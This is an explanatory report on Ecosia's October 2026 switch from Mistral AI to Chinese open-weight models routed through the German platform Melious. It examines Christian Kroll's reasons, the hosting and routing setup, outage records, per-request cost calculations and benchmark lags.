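# Ecosia's switch from Mistral AI to Chinese open-weight models

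## The switch and the companies involved

In October 2026 the Berlin search engine Ecosia said it was replacing Mistral AI, the French company that had supplied most of its artificial intelligence since May. Its new models include three Chinese families, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and the German company Melious runs them on servers in the European Union. Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, announced the switch and explained his reasons in an interview that POLITICO published on 6 October. *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장* (송, 2026) gives the fullest press account, and within a week reports had also appeared in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and English.

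Ecosia is a small search engine, but its switch from Mistral drew a lot of attention. Both companies had marketed themselves as European alternatives to American technology, and Ecosia was dropping Mistral after less than five months, partly on the ground that Mistral was not independent enough.

### The companies

Ecosia runs a search engine and, since 2024, a web browser. According to Wikipedia's *Ecosia*, the German operating company, Ecosia GmbH, dates from 2009, had revenue of €43.2 million in 2025 and held between 0.10 and 0.15 percent of the world search market. Ecosia earns its money from advertisements that Google or Microsoft Bing supply beside the search results, according to its privacy policy, *We protect your privacy*.

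Ecosia puts all of its profits into climate action, mostly tree planting. In October 2026 it put the total so far at more than €104 million and its number of users at 20 million. It calls itself not-for-profit, and it wrote in a May 2026 blog post, *Our AI just got even better*, that "we don't serve shareholders". Its users include public institutions, of which 송 mentions the German federal environment ministry and Britain's National Health Service.

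Ecosia's brand also rests on independence from large American technology companies. Ecosia set up a joint venture with the French search engine Qwant, European Search Perspective (EUSP), to build a European web index called Staan. The index first served users in France, as heise online's *Ecosia and Qwant launch web search via European index* reported, and by September 2026 it also covered Germany, according to Technologist's *Ecosia-Browser läuft jetzt auch auf Linux* (2026). Google and Bing still deliver many of the results. In the press release *Benutzmich!* ("Use me!"), which Ecosia issued in November 2025 on the day of a Berlin summit about European digital sovereignty, Kroll urged governments to start using European products. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a country or company to choose and control the technology it depends on. Kroll defined it in the release as keeping data,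 communication and infrastructure in one's own hands. Eleven months later, he judged that Mistral fell short on sovereignty too.

Mistral says it was founded in April 2023, and it released its first model, 7B, that September. It now has billions of euros from investors including Samsung and Nvidia, and Onizuka (2026) wrote in *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises* that Paris regularly presents it as Europe's best hope against the American and Chinese giants. Mistral makes models and sells access to them from its own servers. In August 2026 it expanded its hosting business with regional services and plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 (Mistral, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026).

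The three Chinese developers differ a good deal in size. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Zhipu, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes GLM, and Moonshot AI, a younger Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. In October, Melious's catalogue included GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and a model from a fourth Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

### Weights, tokens and hosts

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long and expensive process that sets those numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. It produces its answer one token at a time, with a new calculation for each, so a long answer costs more to produce than a short one. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

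A host is a company that runs a model on its servers and sells access to it, whether or not it made the model. OpenAI both makes and hosts GPT-4.1 mini, and because it keeps the weights to itself, customers can get the model only from OpenAI or a firm it has licensed. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone may download and run it within the terms of its licence. The host can then be a company with no connection to the maker. A question put to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 through a German host goes to that host, rather than to Moonshot AI as it would through Moonshot AI's own service.

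Ecosia's help page describes a downloaded model as "just a file on our own servers". That is true of a model Ecosia runs itself, but with Melious the file is on a third company's servers. Ecosia then has to trust that company with its users' questions, though not the developer in China.

Many headlines call these models "open source", and Ecosia treats that term as equivalent to "open-weight". Under a stricter definition, a model is open source only if its developer also publishes what others would need to rebuild it, including information about the training data. Few developers of large models publish all of this.

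### From OpenAI to Melious

Ecosia has two AI features. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the search results, and AI Chat is a chatbot. Their suppliers changed as follows:

- 2025: Ecosia launched Overviews and a chat mode, then under the name AI Search. It said that the chat mode used small models, without naming their maker.
- March 2026: on one help page Ecosia listed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the model behind Ecosia Chat, its earlier chatbot. On another, by 20 March, it already gave Mistral Small 3.2 as the model behind AI Overviews.
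- 21 May 2026: in a revised privacy policy Ecosia listed Mistral as the main provider for AI Chat and OpenAI as the backup.
- 22 May 2026: Ecosia announced on its blog that its AI now ran "almost entirely on a European model provider". The post mentioned neither Mistral nor OpenAI.
- July 2026: the blog still carried the "almost entirely" formula, in Ecosia's *You can now choose AI-free search*, a post about a setting that turns all the AI features off.
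- 6 October 2026: POLITICO published the interview with Kroll. Mistral released a new model, Mistral Large 4, on the same day.

Ecosia's AI Overviews used a Mistral model at least two months before the company announced its move from OpenAI to Mistral in May, though most reports describe the move as a single step. The change in May therefore probably concerned mainly the chatbot. Under the May policy, Ecosia still used OpenAI whenever Mistral was unavailable and reserved the right to use it for limited internal services. Kroll later complained of overloaded servers at Mistral, so the backup may have been used.

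Ecosia's own documents describe Mistral as a supplier, though some coverage in May treated the two companies as partners. Ecosia's blog post wrote of "partnering with European companies" in general but of a "model provider" in particular. Under its privacy policy, users' questions go to Mistral, which returns answers and, under a setting for zero data retention, stores neither. Kroll likewise told POLITICO that Ecosia had been too big a customer for Mistral. Fi Projekt's *Ecosia i Mistral AI se udružili* (2026), a Croatian report whose title means that the two had joined forces, presented the result as a joint chatbot.

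Ecosia had an ordinary supply contract with Mistral, whereas Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Mistral announced a partnership on 16 September 2026. When Ecosia changed suppliers in October, no joint project ended. Ecosia had hinted at a further move in its May post, where it called the European provider a "potential pathway to self-hosting" its AI.

### Kroll's reasons

In the interview Kroll gave five reasons for leaving, which the press reports repeat with small differences:

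- Quality: Mistral's models had disappointed Ecosia and were a year behind the competition, in Kroll's words as Onizuka quoted them.
- Overloaded servers: Ecosia ran into recurring technical problems at Mistral, among them servers that could not carry the load, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026).
- Cost: the new arrangement had roughly halved Ecosia's costs while improving quality and performance, as TechNode also reported.
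- Nuclear power: Ecosia doubted that the large share of nuclear energy in France's electricity supply fitted its environmental goals, a complaint that Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, put in the headline.
- Foreign investors: Mistral depends on international investors' money and so is not truly sovereign, Kroll said, according to 杨 (2026), in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*.

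Mistral did not answer POLITICO's request for comment. At a press conference on 5 October, its co-founder and chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, recommended testing the company's new model as soon as possible and offered early access that same day, 송 reported.

### What Ecosia runs now

Ecosia relies more heavily on open-weight models, "among them" systems from China, according to the summary of heise online's *Adieu Mistral* (2026). This is more accurate than the usual account that Ecosia switched to Chinese models, which also appears in the article's headline. Cadot wrote that Ecosia had replaced the French champion with Chinese models, and Alcolea (2026) wrote the same in *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*.

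The three model families that the reports name as replacements are all Chinese, but Ecosia's contract is with Melious, a German platform. Melious says that it runs its models in eight EU member states and that no data leaves Europe. Nothing in the reports indicates that Ecosia is a customer of Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot AI. TechNode pointed out that the new arrangement gives Ecosia access to several models instead of a single developer's. Ecosia has not published which model it uses for which kind of question.

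Mistral publishes weights too, so the switch was not a move from a closed French model to open Chinese ones. heise online's *Mistral 3* described a family of four models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, that anyone may download under the Apache 2.0 licence. In August 2026 Mistral also began to offer Chinese models to its customers, starting with Zhipu's GLM (TechCentral.ie, 2026). If Ecosia had only wanted a Chinese model on European servers, it could perhaps have stayed with Mistral.

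It is unclear how far the switch has gone. In October, Kroll described the savings as already achieved. Yet on 23 November, Ecosia still told users on its help page that it forwards their chat requests to "our external chat provider, Mistral", and that AI Overviews use Mistral Small 3.2. Elsewhere on the page, it referred to "a combination of open weight models, as well as Mistral". It did not mention Melious there.

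Slow editing may be part of the explanation, because the page is inconsistent and was evidently revised in pieces. In October the outlet Trending Topics, which 송 cites, found Mistral Small 4 listed on Ecosia's help pages as the model for AI Chat. The November text gives no model for the chatbot, but it includes a question about why Ecosia would "consider" models originally developed in China. Ecosia replies that some of the strongest open models come from there, and that a developer has no access to a model once somebody else hosts it. It adds that it already uses several models side by side, including Mistral's, and is looking at open models that it could run on its own servers with renewable energy.

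On this evidence, Ecosia probably now uses open-weight models from several makers for chat, with Mistral still handling some of the traffic, and has left AI Overviews unchanged. That is a more gradual change than the headlines reported. It would also fit how the features are built, since Overviews reach users through Staan and EUSP, and a new contract for the chatbot need not affect them.

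## How Ecosia's AI answers are served, and what they cost

### The path of a question

Both of Ecosia's AI features use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds web pages on the user's question and copies passages from them into a prompt, the text sent to the model, along with the question and some instructions. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Search engines use this method because a language model that answers from its parameters alone has no information about events after its training and cannot reliably give sources.

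An engineering manager who led Ecosia's AI team described an early version of AI Overviews to Asplund, in *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*. At that time the American company Exa, which sells web search to software developers, did most of the work. A question went through these steps:

1. The user typed a question into the search box on ecosia.org.
2. Ecosia's software decided whether to request an AI answer. It left out one-word searches, shopping, and searches for a particular site such as Facebook or LinkedIn. It favoured questions of a sort that had sent earlier users to several websites.
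3. Ecosia's server passed the question to Exa.
4. Exa searched the web, summarised several pages and returned the summary with links to them.
5. Ecosia showed the summary above the ordinary results.

The manager said that between 30 and 40 percent of searches, or about 500,000 a day, produced an Overview. These figures may be old. The manager said the work with Exa began in February 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a feature that Ecosia launched in 2025. The manager also described the index that Ecosia was building with Qwant as still at an early stage.

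Ecosia now uses that index, Staan, and the Mistral Small 3.2 model for its Overviews. Ecosia and Qwant previously relied on results syndicated from other companies, and they built the index partly to sell it to other search engines and AI providers, according to Tech.eu's *Ecosia partners with Qwant, launches own EU search alternative* (2025). Staan presumably finds the pages and the Mistral model summarises them, but Ecosia hasn't published the prompt or explained how the work is divided. Ecosia also receives Wikipedia's content in machine-readable form from Wikimedia Enterprise and uses it in search results and AI answers. The October switch probably didn't change the steps that produce an Overview.

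A user can open AI Chat directly, but Ecosia also sends some searches there automatically, when its software detects a complex question that a chatbot could answer better than a list of links. If the user turns on Web Source Mode, the chatbot takes information from the live web for every question. Ecosia has not said whose index it searches. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the prompt has to contain the earlier messages of the conversation as well as Ecosia's instructions and any passages from the web or uploaded files. The prompt grows with each exchange, so every further question costs a little more than the last.

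From May to October, most of these prompts went to Mistral, which ran the model on its own servers and sent back the answer. Under the new arrangement, Ecosia chooses the model for each prompt, since it uses different models for different types of question, according to its help page. Melious chooses the company whose servers will run that model. Ecosia receives the answer and displays it with its sources. Requests for pictures go instead to Black Forest Labs, a European developer of image models.

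### What Melious does

Melious AI GmbH, based in Saarbrücken, has no data centre of its own. *Melious*, a page by Opper, a firm that resells access to many models, describes the platform as a layer over a network of European hosts and says that customers contract with a German company. The founders told Gcore (2026), which supplies part of Melious's network, that they had started the company in September 2025. In July 2026 they had a little over 300 registered users, many of them start-ups, and were preparing a larger seed funding round for the end of the year. Ecosia has 20 million users and is probably Melious's biggest customer so far.

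Melious' *Providers* lists nine hosts that supply the computing power: Infercom and IONOS in Germany, OVHcloud and Scaleway in France, Regolo in Italy, Berget AI in Sweden, Nebius and Verda in Finland, and Tensorix in Ireland and Finland. The list covers six countries, although Melious counts eight and the press repeated that figure. Some hosts may have servers in other countries. An example response on another Melious page gives its location as the Netherlands.

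For each request Melious ranks the hosts that offer the chosen model. It scores each host on price, speed and environmental impact, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The customer picks the set of weights, and Melious' *Routing* gives five:

| Setting | Price | Speed | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| balanced (default for chat) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| speed | 20% | 70% | 10% |
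| price | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| eco | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| batch (work that can wait) | 80% | 5% | 15% |

Melious calculates the scores from live measurements, including how many tokens per second a host produces, what it charges, how often it has recently failed and how much carbon its local electricity supply emits. Melious has not published how it converts these into scores, but an invented example with scores from 0 to 1 shows the effect of the weights. A cheap, slow host gets 0.9 for price, 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for environment, while a more expensive, faster one gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Under "balanced", the faster host wins by 0.74 to 0.62. Under "price", the cheap host wins by 0.76 to 0.62. Ecosia has not disclosed its setting. Its brand would suggest "eco", but a search engine also has to answer quickly.

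If the chosen host returns an error or takes too long, Melious sends the same request to the next host in the ranking. The customer gets an error message only when every eligible host has failed. Each successful response identifies the host that produced it, so Ecosia can check where its users' questions went. The protection depends on how many hosts run the requested model, and not every host runs every model. Opper lists a single route, in Finland, for the eight models it obtains through Melious. Three of the nine hosts have servers there.

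### Changing models

A program communicates with a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the format of requests and replies. In OpenAI's format, a request consists mainly of a model's name and a list of messages. Many other companies have adopted this format, and Melious accepts both it and Anthropic's. Melious' *Inference API* shows that a customer coming from OpenAI needs to change only the web address and access key in its program. The customer can then switch from Qwen to Kimi by changing the model's name in the request. Melious also maps the names of some closed models to open-weight substitutes, so programs that still use those names keep working.

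Mistral AI's *Pricing* shows that Mistral uses a web address of the same form for chat requests, so Ecosia probably had little code to rewrite in either May or October. The manager told Asplund that the team had also prepared for such moves by keeping details specific to Exa out of the rest of the program, and that leaving Exa would not take several weeks of work.

The manager named latency, the time a user waits for an answer, as the hardest part to replace. Some early requests to Exa took very long, and both companies changed their software to speed them up. Ecosia would have to repeat much of that tuning with any new supplier. The tuning may be harder with Melious than with Mistral, because successive requests can go to hosts with different speeds. If a request times out at one host, the user has already been waiting before the next host receives it.

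Prompts also have to be adapted to each model, because an instruction that makes one model answer briefly and cite its sources may have a weaker effect on another. Models also differ in how well they write German or Spanish and in what they refuse to answer. Ecosia says it evaluates performance, environmental impact and user feedback before major changes, and tests models on sensitive questions. Because it uses several models, it has to run those checks for each one, and again whenever it adopts a new version.

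### Overloaded servers

Kroll's complaint about overloaded servers concerns Mistral as a host, but Mistral's models can also run elsewhere. Mistral Small 4, which Ecosia's help pages listed for AI Chat in October, has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Melious offers Mistral models among others. If overload had been the only problem, Ecosia could have kept the model and changed the host.

In April 2026, shortly before Ecosia moved its chatbot to Mistral, Mistral AI's *Status Page* put the API's availability for chat requests at 99.225 percent over the previous 90 days, or almost 17 hours of disruption. Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat, reached 99.894 percent over the same period, or a little over two hours of disruption. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that companies building on Mistral's API had less reliable service than people using Le Chat.

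Intric warned its customers on 17 April that Mistral's performance was degraded and that answers from Mistral Large 3 might take significantly longer than usual, according to *Elevated response times for Mistral 3 Large* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking service Pingoru. Intric declared the problem solved six days later.

The public record for Ecosia's months as a chat customer is thinner. Mistral AI's *Completion API Degraded* describes a fault affecting Mistral Small 4 itself, which lasted only four minutes on 20 May. Its *Elevated error rate on Mistral 3-5* reports a higher error rate on both the API and Le Chat for two hours on 3 June. Outside monitors disagree so widely that their totals are of little use. StatusGator's *Mistral AI Outage Map*, which combines user reports, official notices and automated tests, counted 129 incidents in 30 days in May. Pingoru's *Mistral AI Outage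 History* lists only one incident from April to October, and omits the one Mistral reported on 3 June.

None of this establishes how well Mistral served Ecosia over the summer. The complaint is plausible given the record in spring. A status page would also miss some of the problems an overloaded server can cause a single customer, such as slow answers at busy hours or some rejected requests.

The remark that Ecosia was "too big a customer" is harder to interpret. According to Mistral AI's *Why am I hitting API rate limits*, Mistral limits each customer's requests per second, tokens per minute and tokens per month, and rejects requests that exceed those limits. Ecosia has not published how much its chatbot uses, but the old figure for Overviews was 500,000 requests a day, or about six per second. If each request used 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, Overviews would have averaged about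 1.1 million tokens per minute, and more at busy times.

That is a lot for a standard account, but only about 1,700 of those tokens per second would be output, which a handful of well-equipped servers could probably handle for a small model. Mistral was planning computing capacity on the scale of a gigawatt. If Ecosia's traffic was near this size, the problem was more likely the capacity Mistral had set aside for that model or contract than its total capacity. Mistral sells higher limits and guaranteed service levels on selected APIs for 75 percent above the list price. Neither company has disclosed whether Ecosia paid for this.

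In theory, several hosts running the same weights should be available more often than one. If one host is unavailable 0.775 percent of the time, as Mistral's API was, and a second fails equally often but independently, both are down together only 0.006 percent of the time. Over 90 days, that is about eight minutes of downtime, compared with 17 hours for a single host.

Real failures are less independent than this, because a rush of users can overload all the hosts of a popular model on the same day. Melious's hosts have had trouble too, including with Mistral's models. On 29 May, Scaleway's Mistral Small 3.2 service had errors and slow responses for nearly seven hours after load rose, according to Pingoru's *Performance issues on mistral-small-3.2-24b-instruct-2506* (2026). OVHcloud's Mistral service was slow or unavailable for about two days in late February and early March, according to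 IsDown's *Mistral endpoints incident notification* (2026). But the two failures were almost three months apart, so a customer able to use both hosts could have avoided most of the disruption.

Every request must still pass through Melious, so if its router fails, requests can't reach the nine hosts even when all of them are working. Ecosia could then switch to a competitor such as EUrouter, but it would need to have a second account and the tests ready beforehand. According to EUrouter's *Routing*, EUrouter also ranks European hosts by health and price and retries failed requests on other hosts.

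### Whether costs halved

Kroll claimed that costs had roughly halved, but as 송 pointed out, POLITICO published no earlier cost, benchmark or invoice to check this against. List prices can at least show under what conditions the claim could be true.

Hosts charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output), and they quote both prices per million tokens. The cost of one request is therefore:

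cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

A request might have 3,000 input tokens, enough for a question and several passages from web pages, and 300 output tokens, enough for an answer of two or three paragraphs. These numbers are assumptions, as Ecosia has published none. Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for Mistral Small 4, so the request would cost (3,000 × 0.15 + 300 × 0.60) / 1,000,000 = $0.00063, or about a sixteenth of a cent.

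For the Chinese models, EUrouter's *Tensorix* gives the November prices of one of Melious's hosts, and EUrouter's *Nebul* those of a Dutch host outside Melious's network. Ecosia's own contract may have other prices. On these lists the same request costs:

| Model | Host | Input price | Output price | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Tensorix | $0.072 | $0.464 | $0.00036 |
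| GLM 5.3 Flash | Tensorix | $0.10 | $0.35 | $0.00041 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Tensorix | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.00042 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.00063 |
| GLM 5.3 | Tensorix, Nebul | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.0021 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.0068 |
| Kimi K3 | Tensorix | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.0135 |
| Kimi K3 | Nebul | €3.30 | €16.50 | €0.015 |

GLM 5.3 costs more than three times as much as Mistral Small 4, and Kimi K3 at Tensorix costs more than twenty times as much. If Ecosia's chatbot ran on Small 4, as its help pages suggest, and Ecosia paid the list price, it cannot have halved its bill by sending everything to the strongest Chinese models.

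Ecosia could have come close with a cheap model. Qwen3 235B, an older model, would save 44 percent. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them to process each token, and that smaller number largely determines the computing cost. GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B would save about a third. The prices Opper lists for models obtained through Melious are in a similar range. The request would cost about $0.0004 with the cheapest chat model and about $0.004 with the most expensive.

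The saving also depends on what Ecosia paid before. If it paid the 75 percent surcharge for guaranteed service, a request to Small 4 cost $0.0011, and switching to a host that sold the same model at list price would have cut the bill by 43 percent. In that case, Ecosia could also send some requests to better models and still halve its costs. If it sends a share *s* of its requests to GLM 5.3 and the rest to GLM 5.3 Flash, the average cost is $0.00041 × (1 − *s*) + $0.0021 × *s*, which stays below half the old cost as long as *s* is no more than about 9 percent. If the harder questions go to Kimi K3 instead, the limit is about 1 percent. If the chatbot had previously used Mistral Medium 3.5, moving all of its requests to GLM 5.3 would save almost 70 percent.

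So whether the claim is true depends on which model handles which requests, as well as on the models and their prices. Ecosia has not published how it divides the requests.

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and hosts normally bill it as output. If GLM 5.3 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 300-token answer, the request would cost $0.0061 instead of $0.0021. AI Chat's Think Longer Mode, which gives the model more time to reason, probably raises the cost in this way. Hosts also discount input they have recently processed, such as the instructions that open every prompt. Tensorix charges $0.15 per million tokens for such cached input to GLM 5.3, instead of $0.50. If a third of the prompt qualified, the $0.0021 request would cost about 17 percent less.

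### The cost of searching

Searching the web may cost Ecosia more than running the model. The manager told Asplund that Ecosia paid Exa about $300,000 a month, at a fixed rate per thousand queries. At 500,000 Overviews a day, that is two cents each, roughly thirty times what the assumed request would cost with Mistral Small 4. Exa's fee covered both the search and the summary. Mistral, too, charges far more for searching than for writing. Its web search tool costs $30 per thousand calls, or three cents each.

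If Ecosia pays anything like these rates for its chatbot's web searches, a cheaper model could not by itself have halved the cost of an answer that needs a search. Kroll may have meant only the cost of the model, or he may have included a cheaper way of searching, since Melious told Gcore in July that it was adding a web search tool on European infrastructure.

Ecosia has to pay for all this out of advertising. The manager said that AI search on its own lost money on each user, and that the company accepted the loss because AI answers brought people back. In Ecosia's experiments, seeing AI answers raised the number of new users who returned after seven days by 5 to 10 percent, depending on the market, and after thirty days by 3 to 5 percent. About 70 percent of searches still ran without an AI answer and earned money from advertisements as before. Because Ecosia paid per query, the team considered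 cost whenever it decided whether to show an Overview. A lower price per answer would let Ecosia show AI answers more often, so its total spending might not fall.

### Why open weights get cheaper

Customers who find an open-weight model too expensive at one host can move to another and keep the model, which they can't do with a closed model such as GPT-4.1 mini. The hosts all run the same model, none of them had to pay to train it, and a customer can switch by changing a web address. This competition pushes the price down towards the cost of chips, electricity and staff, plus a margin.

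Hosts still charge different prices for the same model. In the autumn of 2026, GLM 5.3 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens at Tensorix and Nebul, and $0.56 and $2.50 at CloudSigma. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* listed prices of $1.40 and $4.40 for an immediate answer, and half as much for an answer within 24 hours, which is too slow for a search engine. At the immediate price, the assumed request would cost more than two and a half times as much at Doubleword as at Tensorix. Prices for an older Kimi model vary to a similar degree. DeepInfra's *Kimi K2.6 Pricing Guide 2026* (2026) reports average prices between $1.15 and $2.15 per million tokens across nine hosts, with large differences in speed, though DeepInfra is itself a host and has an interest in the comparison.

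Under most settings, a router such as Melious automatically sends more requests to a host that lowers its price. Even with this competition, some models remain expensive. Kimi K3, for example, has a high price at both Tensorix and Nebul, which charge about the same. Very large models need many expensive chips at once, and few hosts may want to keep those chips ready for a model with modest demand.

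Independent hosts also compete to serve Mistral's open-weight models. Nebul sells Mistral Large 3 at $0.55 and $1.65 per million tokens, while Mistral itself charges slightly less, at $0.50 and $1.50. Mistral charges $1.40 and $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which is between Tensorix's and Nebul's prices. These prices don't indicate that Mistral generally charges more than other hosts for the same weights. If Ecosia's saving came from lower token prices, it probably got them by choosing a different model or through the terms of its contract.

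### The cost of longer tasks

Prices per token don't account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs each model through the same tasks for its Intelligence Index, which combines the scores from several tests, and reports the average cost per task. Mistral Large 4 cost $1.13 per task, according to 송. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 cost about $2 each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.27.

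These tasks are much longer than a search question; $2 would pay for nearly a thousand of the assumed requests to GLM 5.3. The results still show that token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Tensorix charges six times as much per input token for Kimi K3 as for GLM 5.3, and more than seven times as much per output token, yet a finished task costs about the same with either model. Even if Artificial Analysis used a price as high as Doubleword's for GLM 5.3, that model must have used at least twice as many tokens as Kimi K3.

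For demanding work, two of the models Ecosia adopted cost more than Mistral's newest model, Large 4. Mistral released Large 4 only after Ecosia had decided to leave, so Ecosia could hardly have taken this into account. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about a quarter as much per task as Large 4 and scored slightly higher on the index. Melious offers it, but the press reports do not list it among the models Ecosia has adopted.

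## Whether Mistral's models were a year behind

According to 杨's report, Kroll said Mistral was "a full year" behind its competitors, but he did not say which competitors he meant or how he had measured the gap. Published test scores support his claim fairly well for the small models that Ecosia used, but not for Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released on the day the interview appeared.

### The models Ecosia used

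As 송 pointed out, neither Small 3.2, the model behind AI Overviews, nor Small 4, listed for AI Chat, is among Mistral's largest models. According to Artificial Analysis, Small 3.2 has 24 billion parameters and was released on 20 June 2025, and Small 4 was released on 16 March 2026 (*Mistral Small 4*).

Small 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 119 billion parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses 6.5 billion parameters per token. It can answer directly or reason first.

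Kroll's verdict on "Mistral" is therefore based on two small models, one of them already 15 months old when he gave it. Small models are a sensible choice for a search engine because they are cheap and fast. Ecosia also seems to have kept the older model for Overviews, so Kroll's disappointment was probably with the chatbot.

### How the Intelligence Index works

Kroll's claim needs a common scale, and most of the press used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, combines nine tests in four categories. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives these weights:

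| Category | Tests and their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about a long document (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks on a command line (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, research-level physics (10%) |
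| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and the tendency to invent answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, very hard expert questions (10%) |

Artificial Analysis multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46 percent on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 0.15, so FrontierCode adds 6.9 points to the model's total of 58.

Very little of the index resembles what Ecosia uses a model for. Half the score comes from coding and science, and 70 percent comes from tests in which the model uses software tools. The test closest to summarising web pages, GDP.pdf, has the model answer from a document in its prompt and counts for 5 percent. The index is also mainly in English, while many of Ecosia's users search in German or French.

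Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, because the tests got harder. Small 4 had 27 points in March 2026, but the same model has 20 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, 11 in *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* and 4 in *All Releases*.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models approach full marks or when it suspects that developers are tuning their models to the questions. In early September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as saturated and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later it replaced a banking test and moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Small 4's score of 27 points from March therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a rival's score from October.

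### Measuring the lag

"A year behind" can be given an exact meaning. For any score on one version of the index:

lag = date Mistral reached the score − date a rival open-weight model first reached it

For a small model, the version of the Intelligence Index to use is 4.0, which was current when Mistral released Small 4. That version averaged ten tests, and the best model at its launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Small 4 scored 27 with reasoning, compared with 15 for Small 3.2 and 23 for the much bigger Mistral Large 3, according to an Artificial Analysis statement reproduced in OKX's *Trending topics*.

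OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of almost the same size as Small 4, scored 33 on that version, six points more than Small 4. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, a little over seven months before Small 4. A weaker model may have reached Small 4's score of 27 even earlier, so Small 4 was at least seven months behind.

For a large model, the right version is 4.3.2, on which Mistral's Large 4 debuted with 38.4 points on 6 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* records that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored 44.8 on the same version.

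| Mistral model | Score | Index version | Mistral's date | Rival and its date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | 27 | 4.0 | 16 March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | at least 7 months |
| Large 4 | 38.4 | 4.3.2 | 6 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | at least 1 to 2 months |

The lag for Large 4 is also a minimum, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. In mid-June, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model, with 51 points on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 60 on version 4.1.1 and 44.8 on version 4.3.2. If GLM-5.2's score fell by the same number of points or the same proportion, it would be between 36 and 38 on the later version, just below Large 4's. So probably no open-weight model had reached Large 4's level by mid-June, and the lag was less than four months. This estimate mixes versions,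 so it is less reliable than the two figures in the table.

The starting date is also somewhat uncertain. Artificial Analysis first listed GLM-5.3 as a proprietary model, so Zhipu seems to have offered it as a service before publishing the weights. Mistral did the same with Large 4, whose weights came out on 29 October.

Both lags are shorter than a year, but they measure how far behind Mistral was on the day it released a model, and customers use a model for months afterwards. When the interview appeared, Small 4 was almost seven months old, and 14 months had passed since gpt-oss-120b surpassed the score that Small 4 would later reach. The gap was larger for Small 3.2. If the index is any guide, Kroll's "year" fairly describes what Ecosia's users were getting.

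Ecosia could have closed part of that gap by moving to a newer model. An open-weight model doesn't improve after release, so a company that stays with one falls further behind every month, whoever made it. But Mistral had little better to offer. On version 4.3.2, its Medium 3.5 scored only 14 points and Large 3 scored 9. At list prices, Medium 3.5 also cost more than ten times as much per request as Small 4.

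Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash scored 41.8, more than Large 4, yet at list prices it costs about a third less per request than Small 4. This is the strongest evidence for Kroll's statement that Ecosia had cut costs and raised quality at the same time. The evidence is limited because models usually earn their index scores with long chains of reasoning, which Ecosia would also have to pay for.

### Mistral Large 4

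Mistral responded to such comparisons with a far bigger model, Large 4. Mistral says the model has about 1 trillion parameters and that it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reported that the training took about two months.

Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters per token according to Mistral's documentation, and 52 billion according to 송. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that only the higher figure includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back again. On either count, Large 4 uses at least seven times as many parameters per token as Small 4.

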